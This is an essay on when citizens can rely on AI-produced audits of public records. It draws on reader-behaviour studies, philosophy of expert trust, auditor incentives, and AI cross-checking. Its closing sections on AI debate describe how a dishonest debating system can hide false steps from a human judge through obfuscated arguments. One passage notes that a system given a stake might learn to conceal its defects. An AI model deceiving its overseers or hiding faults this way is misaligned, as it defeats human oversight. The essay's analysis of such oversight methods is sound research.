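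Education research is more favourable on the whole. *The calculator analogy*, a paper on the intellectual habits people need to use language models, reviews four meta-analyses from 2025. In all four, language model use was associated with moderate to large gains in achievement. In one, the gains in students' autonomy were smaller and more fragile. But students usually have teachers who set and mark exercises, while citizens reading an audit have no one to check their understanding.

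### How often readers check

Behavioural data on ordinary readers are scarce. The most useful come from the Pew Research Center, which in 2025 analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults. When a Google search produced an AI summary, people clicked on a link in the summary in 1 per cent of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent. Without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent of visits.

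The comparison was not an experiment, and the searches that trigger summaries tend to be questions, which a couple of sentences can often answer. Many people also had no reason to check, because little depended on the answer. Still, if 10,000 people read an AI summary of an audit and clicked at the same rate, 100 would open a source. If each of those 100 checked one random claim out of 200, the chance that anyone checked a given claim would be about 39 per cent.

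Links alone do not seem to deepen readers' understanding much. Melumad and Yun gave some people a version of ChatGPT that put live web links beside its summary. Melumad reports that once these people had the summary, they were not motivated to read the sources, and their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who used ordinary Google search. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Search* that little is known about how people who use language models browse the rest of the web.

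Much of the remaining evidence is self-reported. For *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drafts academic literature reviews and requires the user to approve its work at several points. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people, mostly students and researchers, rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two chose 4 or 5 out of 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

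The paper interprets the first group as people who would accept unverified text. That may be right, but the study did not record whether anyone checked anything. Someone who rates a tool highly may still open the sources, and someone who rates it poorly may not. The ratings may partly reflect a general attitude to AI, since people who trusted the tool more also expected it to save them more time, although none of them had completed a full review with it.

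Self-reports of learning can be unreliable. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a chatbot that helps voters compare parties gave a median rating of 5 out of 7 to the statement that they had "gained more understanding of the political landscape". Daily chatbot users had about 2.4 times the odds of reporting a larger gain compared with people who rarely or never used chatbots. They may have learned more, or they may just like chatbots, and only a test could show which. In *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement than a control group but scored lower on a test.

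People do check claims when they are asked to and checking is easy. Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, built a browser extension that puts an automatic AI fact-checker, an AI chat, the underlying data table and a chart-drawing tool beside an article. The software logged how 22 readers used it on an article about the film industry. They drew their own charts for 67 per cent of the claims they investigated, and in 55 instances they did so after the AI had given its verdict. They each reached about six verdicts in 24 minutes. But these readers were graduates who knew they were in a study of fact-checking, so the figures describe willing and skilled readers rather than most people.

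### Spotting the planted error

The best-known warning about AI fact-checks comes from an experiment that Matthew DeVerna and colleagues published in 2024, using an early version of ChatGPT. Americans judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw ChatGPT's assessment of each headline, some could choose to open it, some saw fact-checks by people, and a control group saw no fact-checks. ChatGPT labelled 90 per cent of the false headlines as false, but it gave an unsure verdict on most of the true ones and labelled some of them false.

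On average, ChatGPT's assessments did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human fact-checks did. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT had wrongly labelled them false, and believed false headlines more when it had labelled them uncertain. Participants who chose to open the AI's assessments were more likely to believe false headlines, although people who choose to look may differ from those who don't.

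In a later study, Thinh and colleagues planted six claims in the film article, three of them true, two misleading and one that could not be settled from the data. Of the 79 verdicts that allow a comparison, 45 concerned true claims. The automatic checker, which ran on GPT-4.1, judged these correctly 44 times and the readers 42 times. So the newer tool rarely misjudged true claims, unlike the older one.

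Of 29 verdicts on the misleading claims, the checker got 12 right and the readers 15, even though the readers had the data in front of them. Most of the mistakes concerned the claim that audiences everywhere prefer serious stories. The data don't support that conclusion, though it was based on a correct statistic, that dramas have the highest average rating. The checker could confirm the statistic, and most of the time that was apparently enough for both the checker and the reader. "The report identified $117 million in savings" would be misleading in the same way.

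The averages suggest that readers were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Their mean confidence was 6.35 out of 7 overall and 6.6 for verdicts of "verified", which include most of the misjudged misleading claims. Readers did recognise the unanswerable claim in 3 of 5 cases, and the checker never did. With 22 participants and three difficult claims, the percentages could easily differ in another article, but the study suggests that checking a fact does not by itself protect a reader from a bad inference.

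### Illusions of understanding

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, warned about high confidence in wrong judgements in a 2024 *Nature* article, "Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research". They argue that scientists are drawn to AI tools because these seem to make up for limited human time, attention and objectivity. Scientists may then treat the tools as trusted partners in producing knowledge and stop noticing what they do not understand.

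"Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research" (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) describes three illusions that AI tools may create. People may overestimate how deeply they can explain something because the tool has an explanation. They may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those the tool can test. They may also think the tool has no point of view, although it reflects the views in its training data and those of the people who built it. If everyone uses the same tools, other methods and perspectives may disappear, and scientists may produce more while understanding less.

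All three apply to audits in much the same way. A resident may feel that she could explain a finding until a neighbour asks her to. She may mistake an audit of the published contracts for an audit of all spending. She may also accept "munchable" as a neutral classification, even though one man wrote the criteria for it.

Psychologists had evidence for the first illusion long before chatbots. In a 2002 study by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, people rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then lowered their ratings after writing out how the devices work. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb found in 2016 that people claim to understand an invented phenomenon better if they have heard that scientists can explain it, even without being told the explanation. An audit with an AI's explanation attached may have a similar effect on readers.

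The evidence on AI is less clear. Messeri and Crockett made an argument about scientists and did not test it. Melumad and Yun's results do not fit it very well, because participants who learned from a language model reported learning less than those who used search. They seem to have known that their knowledge was thin. The illusion may be strongest when the tool confirms something that a reader can partly check, as in the film study. Asking people to write out the explanation before they rate their understanding would be a simple test, and a simple remedy for anyone tempted to share an audit.

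### Enough to act on

A good reply to this is that citizens never understood most audits. Hardly anybody read the 79 pages before AI tools arrived, so we should compare reading a short AI-written verdict with knowing nothing at all. A voter deciding whether to complain to her representative needs to know that the figure is wrong and roughly how much it matters, but not how government contracts work.

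Political science offers some support. Arthur Lupia (1994) surveyed Californians who had just voted on five competing proposals to reform car insurance. Voters who knew little about the proposals, but knew which one the insurance industry favoured, voted much like well-informed voters. Whether "the AI says it is wasteful" can stand in for detailed knowledge in the same way depends on whether the AI deserves to be believed, which is a question of trust rather than understanding.

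The reply is right about voting and signing petitions, where a person needs only a verdict, but it is weaker when someone disputes that verdict. A reader who had only the verdict "the VA exaggerated" would have no way to choose between it and the VA press secretary's claim that the inspector general had confirmed the savings. If the reader could pass the second test, they would see that the press secretary had counted money the department had already spent.

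Understanding a finding also lets people reuse it. Delaware will publish another savings total next year, and a resident who understood this year's will know to ask how much of the new total has reached the budget, without waiting for another audit. Not everyone needs to be able to do this, but if nobody at a council meeting can explain the audit, the official's version of it will probably prevail.

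## When it is reasonable to trust a source one cannot check

Few people at that council meeting could check the town's accounts either. They accept the accounts because a professional signed them, just as they accept a court's reading of a statute or a laboratory's report on the drinking water. If that is reasonable, it seems unfair to ask more of an AI-produced audit. Whether the comparison holds depends on why it is reasonable to trust professionals, courts and laboratories.

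### Why relying on experts can be rational

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is a classic defence of believing what one cannot check. He starts with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of the carburettor. He could investigate any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to investigate them all.

Hardwig considers an expert, A, and a layman, B. Suppose A has evidence for a claim, and B has good reasons to think so because he knows that A has done the necessary inquiry. Hardwig thinks B then has good reason to believe the claim, even if B could not do the inquiry himself, judge the evidence or understand it. Anyone who denies this has to accept that most beliefs in a complex society are irrational, and that people become less rational as their society learns more. Experts depend on each other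 in the same way. Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom could not have explained how the team arrived at a given number.

Hardwig concludes that a layman should usually not make up his own mind where experts have a view. The layman may raise objections, but only the experts can judge whether the objections are any good. This rule does not cover the VA's contract tool, because Hardwig reserves the word "expert" for people whose inquiry has been "sustained, prolonged, and systematic". Lavingia's one-day tool processed only the opening of each contract. It would be absurd for a hospital clerk to defer to the tool, because any clerk could see that a clinic needs the internet.

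Hardwig also insists that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. A resident may believe a journalist who believes a tool, but if the tool received only a fifth of the spending records, as in the Apertura case, nobody in the chain has the evidence. A resident can ask which records the tool received without knowing accounting, and a log of the files and pages it loaded would be enough to answer her.

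It is debatable whether a language model can have reasons or evidence, but either way, readers need evidence about how often its output is right. People rely on thermometers, which have no reasons for their readings, because somebody compared thermometers of that type with a known standard.

Hardwig held that B's reasons are not themselves evidence for the claim. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, drops that thesis but still treats dependence on experts as important. If an expert's word is ordinary evidence, a layman can weigh it against other evidence, so the clerk need not ignore what she knows about clinics. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, accepts that deference is presumptively rational but points out a political drawback, which is that it ends public debate. Many people want an audit in order to start such a debate.

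Hardwig accepts that a layman may refuse to defer to an expert on the grounds that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. He thinks these suspicions matter more for laymen than for fellow experts, who can test the arguments and will discover a colleague's bias. When experts disagree, he thinks the layman should suspend judgement or admit that his choice has no rational basis.

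### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks a layman often has some basis for choosing between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence the layman can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and ratings, signs of interest or bias, and track records. A citizen faces the same problem when an agency denies an AI-produced audit's finding that its programme is wasteful.

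A novice usually can't judge whether two experts' arguments are sound, but she can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman treats this as a modest sign of expertise. He is warier of quick and smooth answers, because well-coached witnesses can produce them too. Both signs are nearly useless for judging a language model, because it can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection.

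A second expert's agreement helps only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Suppose a tool labels a savings claim "overstated" 80 per cent of the time when it is overstated and 20 per cent of the time when it is not. If a reader starts at even odds, that label raises her confidence that the claim is overstated to 80 per cent. Agreement from a second, independent source with the same accuracy raises it to 94 per cent, while a source that repeats the first leaves it at 80. If the second source agrees 90 per cent of the time when the first is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong, her confidence rises to only about 86 per cent.

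If a thousand residents ask the same chatbot the same question, the later answers may therefore add almost nothing to the first. Whether different AI systems are independent enough to confirm each other is a separate problem. In Delaware, the CoastTV report was worth more than a second chatbot's opinion would have been, because it was much less likely to repeat the first chatbot's mistakes. It matters for the same reason that auditors and journalists keep examining records themselves. Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that thinking for oneself is still the right ideal for experts, even if laypeople should often defer.

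Credentials work because established experts have tested a candidate's methods and knowledge. An accountant who passes a hard examination can almost certainly do the simpler parts of the job. That inference is weaker for AI, because a model may pass the examination and then invent a citation. A credential for a model would also have to specify the version tested and the instructions and cut-offs used, because the same model is a much worse auditor with a 10,000-character limit.

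Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A language model has no fee to protect, which is a real advantage over some human auditors. But the people who choose the criteria, write the prompt and decide what to publish may well have an interest in the result. If a tool calls a harmless programme wasteful in one run out of ten, somebody who runs it ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one such verdict, and can publish only that one.

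Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence that a source can be trusted. His example is the statement that people in Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130. Only an expert can judge it now, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it was true. People who repeatedly get such things right must have special knowledge. An AI auditor could build a track record in the same way by predicting which of Delaware's 164 projects will reduce spending in a later budget. It could also audit old records whose errors official auditors have since established. It would be very hard to identify the sixteen most overstated of the VA's 446 entries by luck, whereas a guess about whether the total was exaggerated has a fair chance of being right.

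The test cases would have to be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the model might have learned the published findings. There would also have to be many of them, since a tool that made no serious error in 59 test audits could still have a true error rate as high as 5 per cent. People hardly learn from an adviser's record without feedback, so somebody has to collect and publish the results. Goldman adds that experts who have proved themselves pass credibility on to the people they train. It is much less safe to assume that one version of a model passes credibility on to the next, because the new version may be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled well.

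### Reasons to tell the truth

Goldman's evidence mostly concerns what kind of source a speaker is. A reader can also ask whether the speaker's situation gives him a reason to be honest. Lupia's *The Democratic Dilemma* (2004) presents a model from the 1998 book of the same name, which he wrote with the political scientist Mathew McCubbins.

In one model, a listener has to decide whether an option is better or worse for her than the alternative. A speaker tells her "better" or "worse", but she is unsure whether he knows the answer and whether he shares her interests. If he knows the answer, he tells the truth when their interests are the same and lies when they are opposed. It makes sense for her to follow his advice only if she thinks he might know the answer and is more likely than not to share her interests.

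Outside forces, such as checking, can replace common interests between a speaker and a listener. Suppose the speaker certainly knows the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. If the chance of common interests is 30 per cent, his statement is true 30 per cent of the time, and the listener should not believe it. But if somebody checks the statement with probability *v* and corrects any error before she hears it, the statement she hears is true with probability *v* + 0.3(1 − *v*). This exceeds one half once *v* is above about 29 per cent, and she can then believe the statement without knowing whether anyone checked it.

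Penalties for lying can have a similar effect. So can effort that the listener can observe, because a speaker who works hard to say something presumably thinks it matters. Now that AI can produce a long report with little effort, the length of a report no longer shows that somebody cared enough to spend weeks on it.

Lupia and McCubbins tested their model with people who earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser told them "heads" or "tails", and hidden rolls of a die determined whether the adviser knew the result and whether he gained when the listener was right or when she was wrong. Lupia concludes that people can choose competently without detailed information if their beliefs about the speaker are correct. If those beliefs are wrong, the listener follows the advice and chooses badly. From a telephone survey of 1,464 people about prison spending, he and McCubbins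 concluded that a talk-show host's influence depended on whether listeners thought he knew the subject and agreed with them, and that a shared ideology mattered only through its effect on those two beliefs. A citizen who assumes that a chatbot is knowledgeable and on her side may therefore be easy to persuade, whatever the quality of the audit.

### How large a penalty has to be

The penalty condition has a simple version, cruder than their model. If a speaker gains *G* from a false statement, and loses *L* if somebody detects it, which happens with probability *p*, then lying does not pay when

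*pL* ≥ *G*.

Suppose a consultancy would gain $1 million by issuing a false clean report on a client, and outsiders would discover the falsehood 2 per cent of the time. The penalty would have to be at least $50 million to deter the consultancy. If outsiders discovered the falsehood 10 per cent of the time, $10 million would be enough. A consultancy with only $3 million to lose cannot pay either sum, so a penalty can deter it only if the chance of discovery is at least one in three.

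A consultancy that sells many reports is easier to deter from falsifying them if the discovery of one false report leads someone to re-examine the rest. Suppose it issues 50 false reports, gains $1 million from each, and faces a 2 per cent chance of discovery on each. The chance that at least one is discovered is 64 per cent, so a penalty of about $79 million for the whole batch would outweigh the total gain of $50 million. Without re-examination, each report would need its own penalty of $50 million. Re-examination works well for AI audits because one tool usually leaves similar traces in all of them.

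Penalties affect how much care people take as well as whether they lie, which matters because most mistakes in AI-produced audits are not lies. Suppose better checking costs $40,000 per audit and cuts the chance of a serious error from 10 to 2 per cent, and that outsiders discover a quarter of serious errors. The checking then reduces the chance of a penalty by 2 percentage points, so it pays for itself only if the penalty is at least $2 million. A penalty cannot help if the auditor cannot do better, for example because the records are incomplete and he has no other source.

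The citizen seldom knows *p*, *L* or *G*. A public body could tell her something about *p* by re-auditing a random sample of reports and publishing what share it re-audits. She may also be able to guess *G*. The maker of a general chatbot gains nothing if one voter wrongly believes a press release about Delaware, so it has little reason to deceive her, and she should worry mainly about errors. But a company that sells audits to the agencies it audits may lose its next contract if it writes a harsh report.

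### Who pays when an AI is wrong

A model cannot incur *L* because it has no money, licence or career to lose. DeBardeleben (2026), of Los Alamos National Laboratory, makes this point about AI systems that operate scientific computers in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. A human operator who hides a fault knows beforehand that he may lose his job. Engineers can retrain a model or switch it off afterwards, but DeBardeleben does not count this as a penalty in the same sense, because the model had nothing at stake when it acted. The consequences fall on the people and organisations around it, a mismatch he calls accountability asymmetry.

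He partly accepts the reply that nobody punishes autopilots or medical devices either, since the law holds their makers and users responsible. But the prospect of a fine prevents a failure only if the organisation has foreseen that failure and built checks into the system. He also warns against trying to give the model a stake of its own, since a system that wanted to keep its position might learn to conceal its defects.

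DeBardeleben says the asymmetry may be negligible for a system that only reads and summarises. An AI auditor also only reads and writes, but the effect of its verdict depends on who receives it. A chatbot's answer to a voter changes one opinion, whereas a list of "munchable" contracts went to people who could cancel them.

In the VA case, it is hard to find anyone whose losses depended on the tool's accuracy. Lavingia lost his post for talking to a magazine, not for the $34 million errors. Taxpayers paid the settlements for terminated contracts. The suppliers whose contracts ended had the most to lose, but they had not built the tool or chosen the criteria.

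### What human auditors have that AI auditors lack

An accountant who audits a listed company must hold a licence and can lose it. The firm signs the opinion, investors can sue it if the work was negligent, and outside inspectors review a sample of its audits. An ordinary shareholder still cannot check the accounts, but these arrangements together give the auditor a substantial *L* and raise *p*.

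An auditor's approval is not always reliable. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which had hidden large debts and went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, mostly consulting. Enron disclosed these figures to its shareholders, so a layman who applied Goldman's test for interests had grounds for doubt. Andersen's record also gave grounds for doubt, since in June 2001 it had agreed to pay $7 million over its audits of another company, Waste Management. That was far less than Enron paid it in a single year.

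The final penalty was much larger. In 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost all of Andersen's 85,000 employees had left. The firm's worldwide revenue had been about $9 billion a year. If the firm had compared that loss with Enron's $52 million, even a 0.6 per cent chance of discovery should have deterred it. But the partners who looked after Enron enjoyed much of the gain, while the loss fell mostly on people who never worked on the account. The mismatch that DeBardeleben describes therefore also occurs inside human firms, although at Andersen the people who made the decision did at least lose something.

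After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms, and limited the consulting they could sell to the companies they audit. In 2023 inspections, the board's staff judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits reviewed. The staff deliberately pick riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but it is still high enough that AI audits should be judged against the actual record of human auditors rather than against perfection. But citizens know about these human failures because inspectors looked for them, and there is no comparable inspection of AI-produced audits.

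Readers who cannot check an AI's audit could instead trust a licensed person or firm that signs it and accepts liability for it, much as they did before AI. But somebody who works 2,000 hours a year and signs 1,000 audits has two hours for each. Her signature still identifies a person to sue, but it is poor evidence that she has read the records.

### Germany's voting machines

The argument so far assumes that citizens may leave the checking to others if the incentives are right. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) rejected that assumption for elections. In the 2005 federal election, 39 voting districts used electronic machines, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009). The machines stored votes only electronically, and voters saw only a display confirming that the machine had registered their ballot. Two people challenged the use of the machines, and the court found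 it unconstitutional.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that each citizen must be able to check the central steps of an election "reliably and without any special prior technical knowledge". Elections transfer power from the people to parliament, so the public has to be able to see that the transfer was proper. If citizens cannot check the steps themselves, official testing of sample machines, secure storage and criminal penalties for fraud do not make up for it, even together. Publishing the source code does not make up for it either, because only specialists can evaluate it.

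The court also reasoned that manipulating a paper election on any scale takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery, whereas one faulty or altered program can affect every machine that runs it. AI auditors share this weakness, since a fault in a widely used model can appear in thousands of audits, while a careless accountant spoils only his own.

The interior ministry had objected that the public could not scrutinize every technical detail. The court required an independent record that ordinary people can inspect, such as a printout that the voter sees before casting her ballot and that officials keep for a recount. It did not require citizens to understand the software. The court also accepts postal voting, which is harder to observe, because it lets more people take part, but it did not consider speed a good enough reason for an exception. The Chaos Computer Club, a German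 association of hackers that had shown how easily people could tamper with voting machines, welcomed the end of a "culture of expertism". It called the ruling a de facto ban, because paper records cancel the savings from using the machines.

Hardwig and the court can both be right, because they answer different questions. Hardwig asks what it is rational for one person to believe, and the court asks what a state may require its citizens to take on trust. A German voter in 2005 could reasonably have believed the announced result on the officials' word. The court let that result stand because nobody had found signs of malfunction or manipulation, but it did not think such reasonable belief was enough for future elections.

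Audits do not generally need to meet the same standard as elections. An election confers power, and because the ballot is secret, nobody can check the result later by asking each voter. An audit usually gives advice about records that still exist, so somebody can repeat it. The standard would also rule out many good human audits. Ordinary citizens cannot check an actuary's estimate of what a city will owe its pensioners, but the city is still better off with the estimate.

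The case for the court's standard is stronger when a verdict has official force, for example when it ends a contract, stops a benefit or removes an official, because the state is then acting on someone and asking everyone else to accept that it acted properly. A sensible version of the standard would apply to the steps a layperson can follow: the criteria, the list of records examined, the passage behind each finding and how the totals were added up. The audit would still include expert judgements, but readers could see where it relied on them. Publishing the model's code would not meet the standard, for the reason the court gave about voting machines.

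### What an AI audit would have to offer

These arguments suggest five conditions for trusting an AI-produced audit without redoing it. The table applies them to the two audits we know most about.

| Condition | Delaware LIVE's comparison | The VA's contract tool |
|---|---|---|
| The tool processed all the relevant records | Probably, since there were only two documents | No, only the first 2,500 words of each contract |
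| Somebody independent has measured how often this version errs on similar work | Not reported | No, reporters found errors but could not estimate a rate |
| The people who chose the criteria have no stake in the verdict, or readers know what it is | The outlet gains from a good story | A cost-cutting group was looking for contracts to cancel |
| Somebody who controls the quality of the audit stands to lose enough from a bad one | The outlet's reputation with local readers | No sign of it |
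| A layman can check the essential steps | Yes, though without page numbers | Only the criteria, because the results were not public |

The conditions matter to different degrees. A large penalty or a public re-audit can make up for a source's stake in the verdict, as Lupia and McCubbins's model implies. For a voter who runs a chatbot on a public report, the first and last conditions may be enough, because little depends on her conclusion and she can open the report. An agency that cancels contracts based on a verdict should make sure all five are met. Nothing can replace the first condition, because if the tool never received the relevant pages, a perfect record on other audits and a generous liability policy are no reason to believe its conclusions about them.

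## Using a second AI to check the first

A reader who cannot tell whether an audit meets those conditions could ask another AI system to check it. This is inexpensive, and a machine can go through every claim in a long report where a person might check twenty. The second system can repeat the audit without seeing the first result, search the first audit for errors, or argue against the first system in front of a person who decides which is right. All three methods still require somebody to make a judgement.

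### Auditing the records twice

For an independent second audit, another model judges every item using the same records and criteria, without seeing the first model's verdicts. Ordinary software then lists the items on which the two disagree. If two tools had judged the VA's 76,000 contracts, staff could have started their review with the contracts that only one tool flagged. The reader has to decide which verdict is right when the models disagree, and how much confidence to place in their agreement.

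AI checkers may often disagree, because models differ in how strictly they read the same instructions. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three models searched the same 300 solutions to science problems for shortcuts, meaning right answers reached without the analysis the problem was meant to test. Models from Google and Anthropic each flagged about 26 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 flagged 46 per cent, because it treated rules that tightened the criteria as permission to flag more. Somebody who saw only GPT-5.2's list would think that nearly twice as many solutions were faulty. The other two models mostly agreed with each other, so a majority vote should remove many of GPT-5.2's extra flags. Voting helps less on problems that are too hard for the models, because they tended to miss the shortcuts there.

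### What two matching verdicts are worth

Suppose two auditors each miss 10 per cent of the problems in a set of records. If their misses are unrelated, both miss 1 per cent of the problems, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If they tend to miss the same ones, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share that each auditor misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *ρ* at 0.6, this gives 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09, or 6.4 per cent. In records with 500 problems, 32 would get past both auditors instead of five. Once the first auditor has missed a problem, the second misses it 64 per cent of the time.

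There seems to be no measurement of *ρ* for audits of public records. The nearest evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, where researchers can count how often two models choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42 per cent of the time on one collection of test results, compared with 13 per cent for random choices, and 60 per cent of the time on another. Two closely related models reached 97 per cent. More accurate models were also more alike in their errors, so replacing both auditors with better ones would reduce their mistakes but could increase the share they have in common.

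These percentages count only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not values of *ρ*. They probably understate the problem for audits. Two models can choose different wrong answers on a test with four options, but two wrong auditors always agree if the only verdicts are "wasteful" and "not wasteful".

Adding more models may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, but the best single model was right 90.5 per cent. If each model had been right 80 per cent of the time and their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 99.6 per cent of the time. But models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

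At least one of the fifteen models gave the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so in about nine out of ten cases where the majority was wrong, some other model was right. An audit that publishes only the result of a vote leaves out the minority answers. Publishing them shows readers which verdicts to check first, though not which answer is right.

Models may share an error because they learned from similar text, or because the wrong answer would tempt almost anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong option. The cause of an error matters when choosing a second auditor. A model from another company may avoid an error caused by similar training. But if the record itself is misleading, as a headline savings figure can be, other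 models will probably make the same mistake, and a person who understands budgets is a better choice.

A second AI from a different company may still repeat the first one's mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) gave 46 hard science questions to one OpenAI model and three of Anthropic's. All four got six of the questions wrong, and when models from the two companies gave the same wrong answer, they mostly did so with high confidence. The sample was small and exploratory, and the result for shared answers was not statistically significant, so the study suggests a risk but does not establish its size.

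### A critic that searches for errors

The second AI gets the finished audit, and preferably the records too, with instructions to find mistakes. It returns a list of objections, and the reader has to judge whether each one is correct and whether it matters. This should suit the reader better than a second full audit, because an objection can refer to a single page.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten open-access psychology papers, some by changing a statement and some by deleting one, then gave the papers to general models and two commercial reviewing tools to review. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of the errors and cost about 30 cents a paper. The worst caught 30 errors, and all the systems together caught 93.

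That gain came from using different systems. When Litvak ran each general model three times on the same papers, the repeats found nothing new. But the different systems still tended to miss the same errors. If the eleven systems in his results had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about one in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have caught all 100.

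The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about registering the study in advance and about reporting every measure. A careful reviewer would have asked for them, but no system mentioned that they were missing. In the Apertura case, a critic that saw only the government's feed would have had the same problem, because nothing in the feed showed that four-fifths of the money was missing.

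Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and at most a small part of them concerned planted errors. The others may be real faults in the original papers, matters of taste, or nonsense. A reader who spent five minutes on each comment would need more than four hours to check the 51 on an average paper. Longer lists don't necessarily contain more real errors, since the same model with less reasoning made 704 comments and caught only 66 errors. The benchmark also relied on an AI to match comments to planted errors, and Litvak checked only a sample of the matches.

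Some false alarms are easy to recognise. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) describes AI reviewers that received only the text of scientific papers but still made detailed, confident criticisms of the figures. A reader can look at the figures and see that such criticisms are baseless. A false objection about how an agency should have classified a contract is much harder to dismiss. Two critics that raise the same objection may be making the same mistake, for the reasons already given.

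### How a debate is supposed to expose a lie

In a debate, two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. They reasoned that exposing a lie should be easier than defending one, because a liar has to keep a whole story consistent and an opponent needs to find only one flaw.

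Suppose one system argues that a hospital paid twice the normal price for its beds. The other replies that the price included maintenance. The first answers that the hospital had a separate maintenance contract, and the second claims that this contract covered a different building. The judge can now settle the dispute by reading the address on one document, without knowing anything about hospital procurement. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exchange about a large piece of software, which ends with the question of which version of a library the program uses.

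Each exchange narrows the dispute, so the judge examines only a small part of the argument. If every exchange halves the disputed part, twenty exchanges reduce an argument of a million steps to a single step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's effort as the number of bits of the transcript she must inspect. Its main result is that debates can work with very little inspection. For questions whose answer depends on every one of *n* pieces of information, the number of bits must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of *n*, which grows very slowly.

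The citizen still has to judge the last narrow claim and whether it settles the original question. Even if the maintenance contract did cover the same building, the price may have been reasonable because the beds were better. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater could exploit this with claims that were each correct but misleading together. They therefore let the debaters argue about whether the smaller answers support the larger one.

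### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano ran debates between people and found a harder problem, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a few false steps without knowing where they are. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. This is unconvincing, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument.

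Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that it has smaller prime factors without being able to find them. A liar who denies this can choose a number *X* and argue that it has no prime factors below *X* and none above it. One of these claims is false, but his opponent would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work in practice, because a judge might see that one side's claims are much harder to establish than the other's. But they found they could make similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying.

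Random checks are little help to the judge. If one step in a thousand is false, checking twenty of them has a 2 per cent chance of finding it. An agency could defend a savings figure with a thousand small cost allocations that each look sensible, even though one is false.

One earlier repair required the first debater to write out the complete argument in advance, with an answer to every plausible objection. This works in theory, but it gives up the advantage of looking at only a small part of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the two systems different jobs. A prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator states how likely each is to be true. The prover then has to pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that claim in the same way. If neither system can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so a prover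 no longer gains by hiding flaws.

Some correct arguments also lose under this method. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 independent claims all to be true. If each claim is 99.9 per cent likely, the conclusion is about 90 per cent likely. If each is 99 per cent likely, the conclusion falls to 37 per cent. Few people could justify choosing one of these figures over the other, so the estimator can defeat the argument whether or not it is sound. The method therefore guarantees that an honest prover wins only if the prover can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. An honest estimator can defeat false claims even without this condition.

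The outcome of an audit depends heavily on who has to be the prover. If the auditor is the prover, a true accusation with a fragile proof fails, which protects the supplier. If the supplier has to prove that its contract was worth the money, a true claim with a fragile proof also fails, which hurts the supplier.

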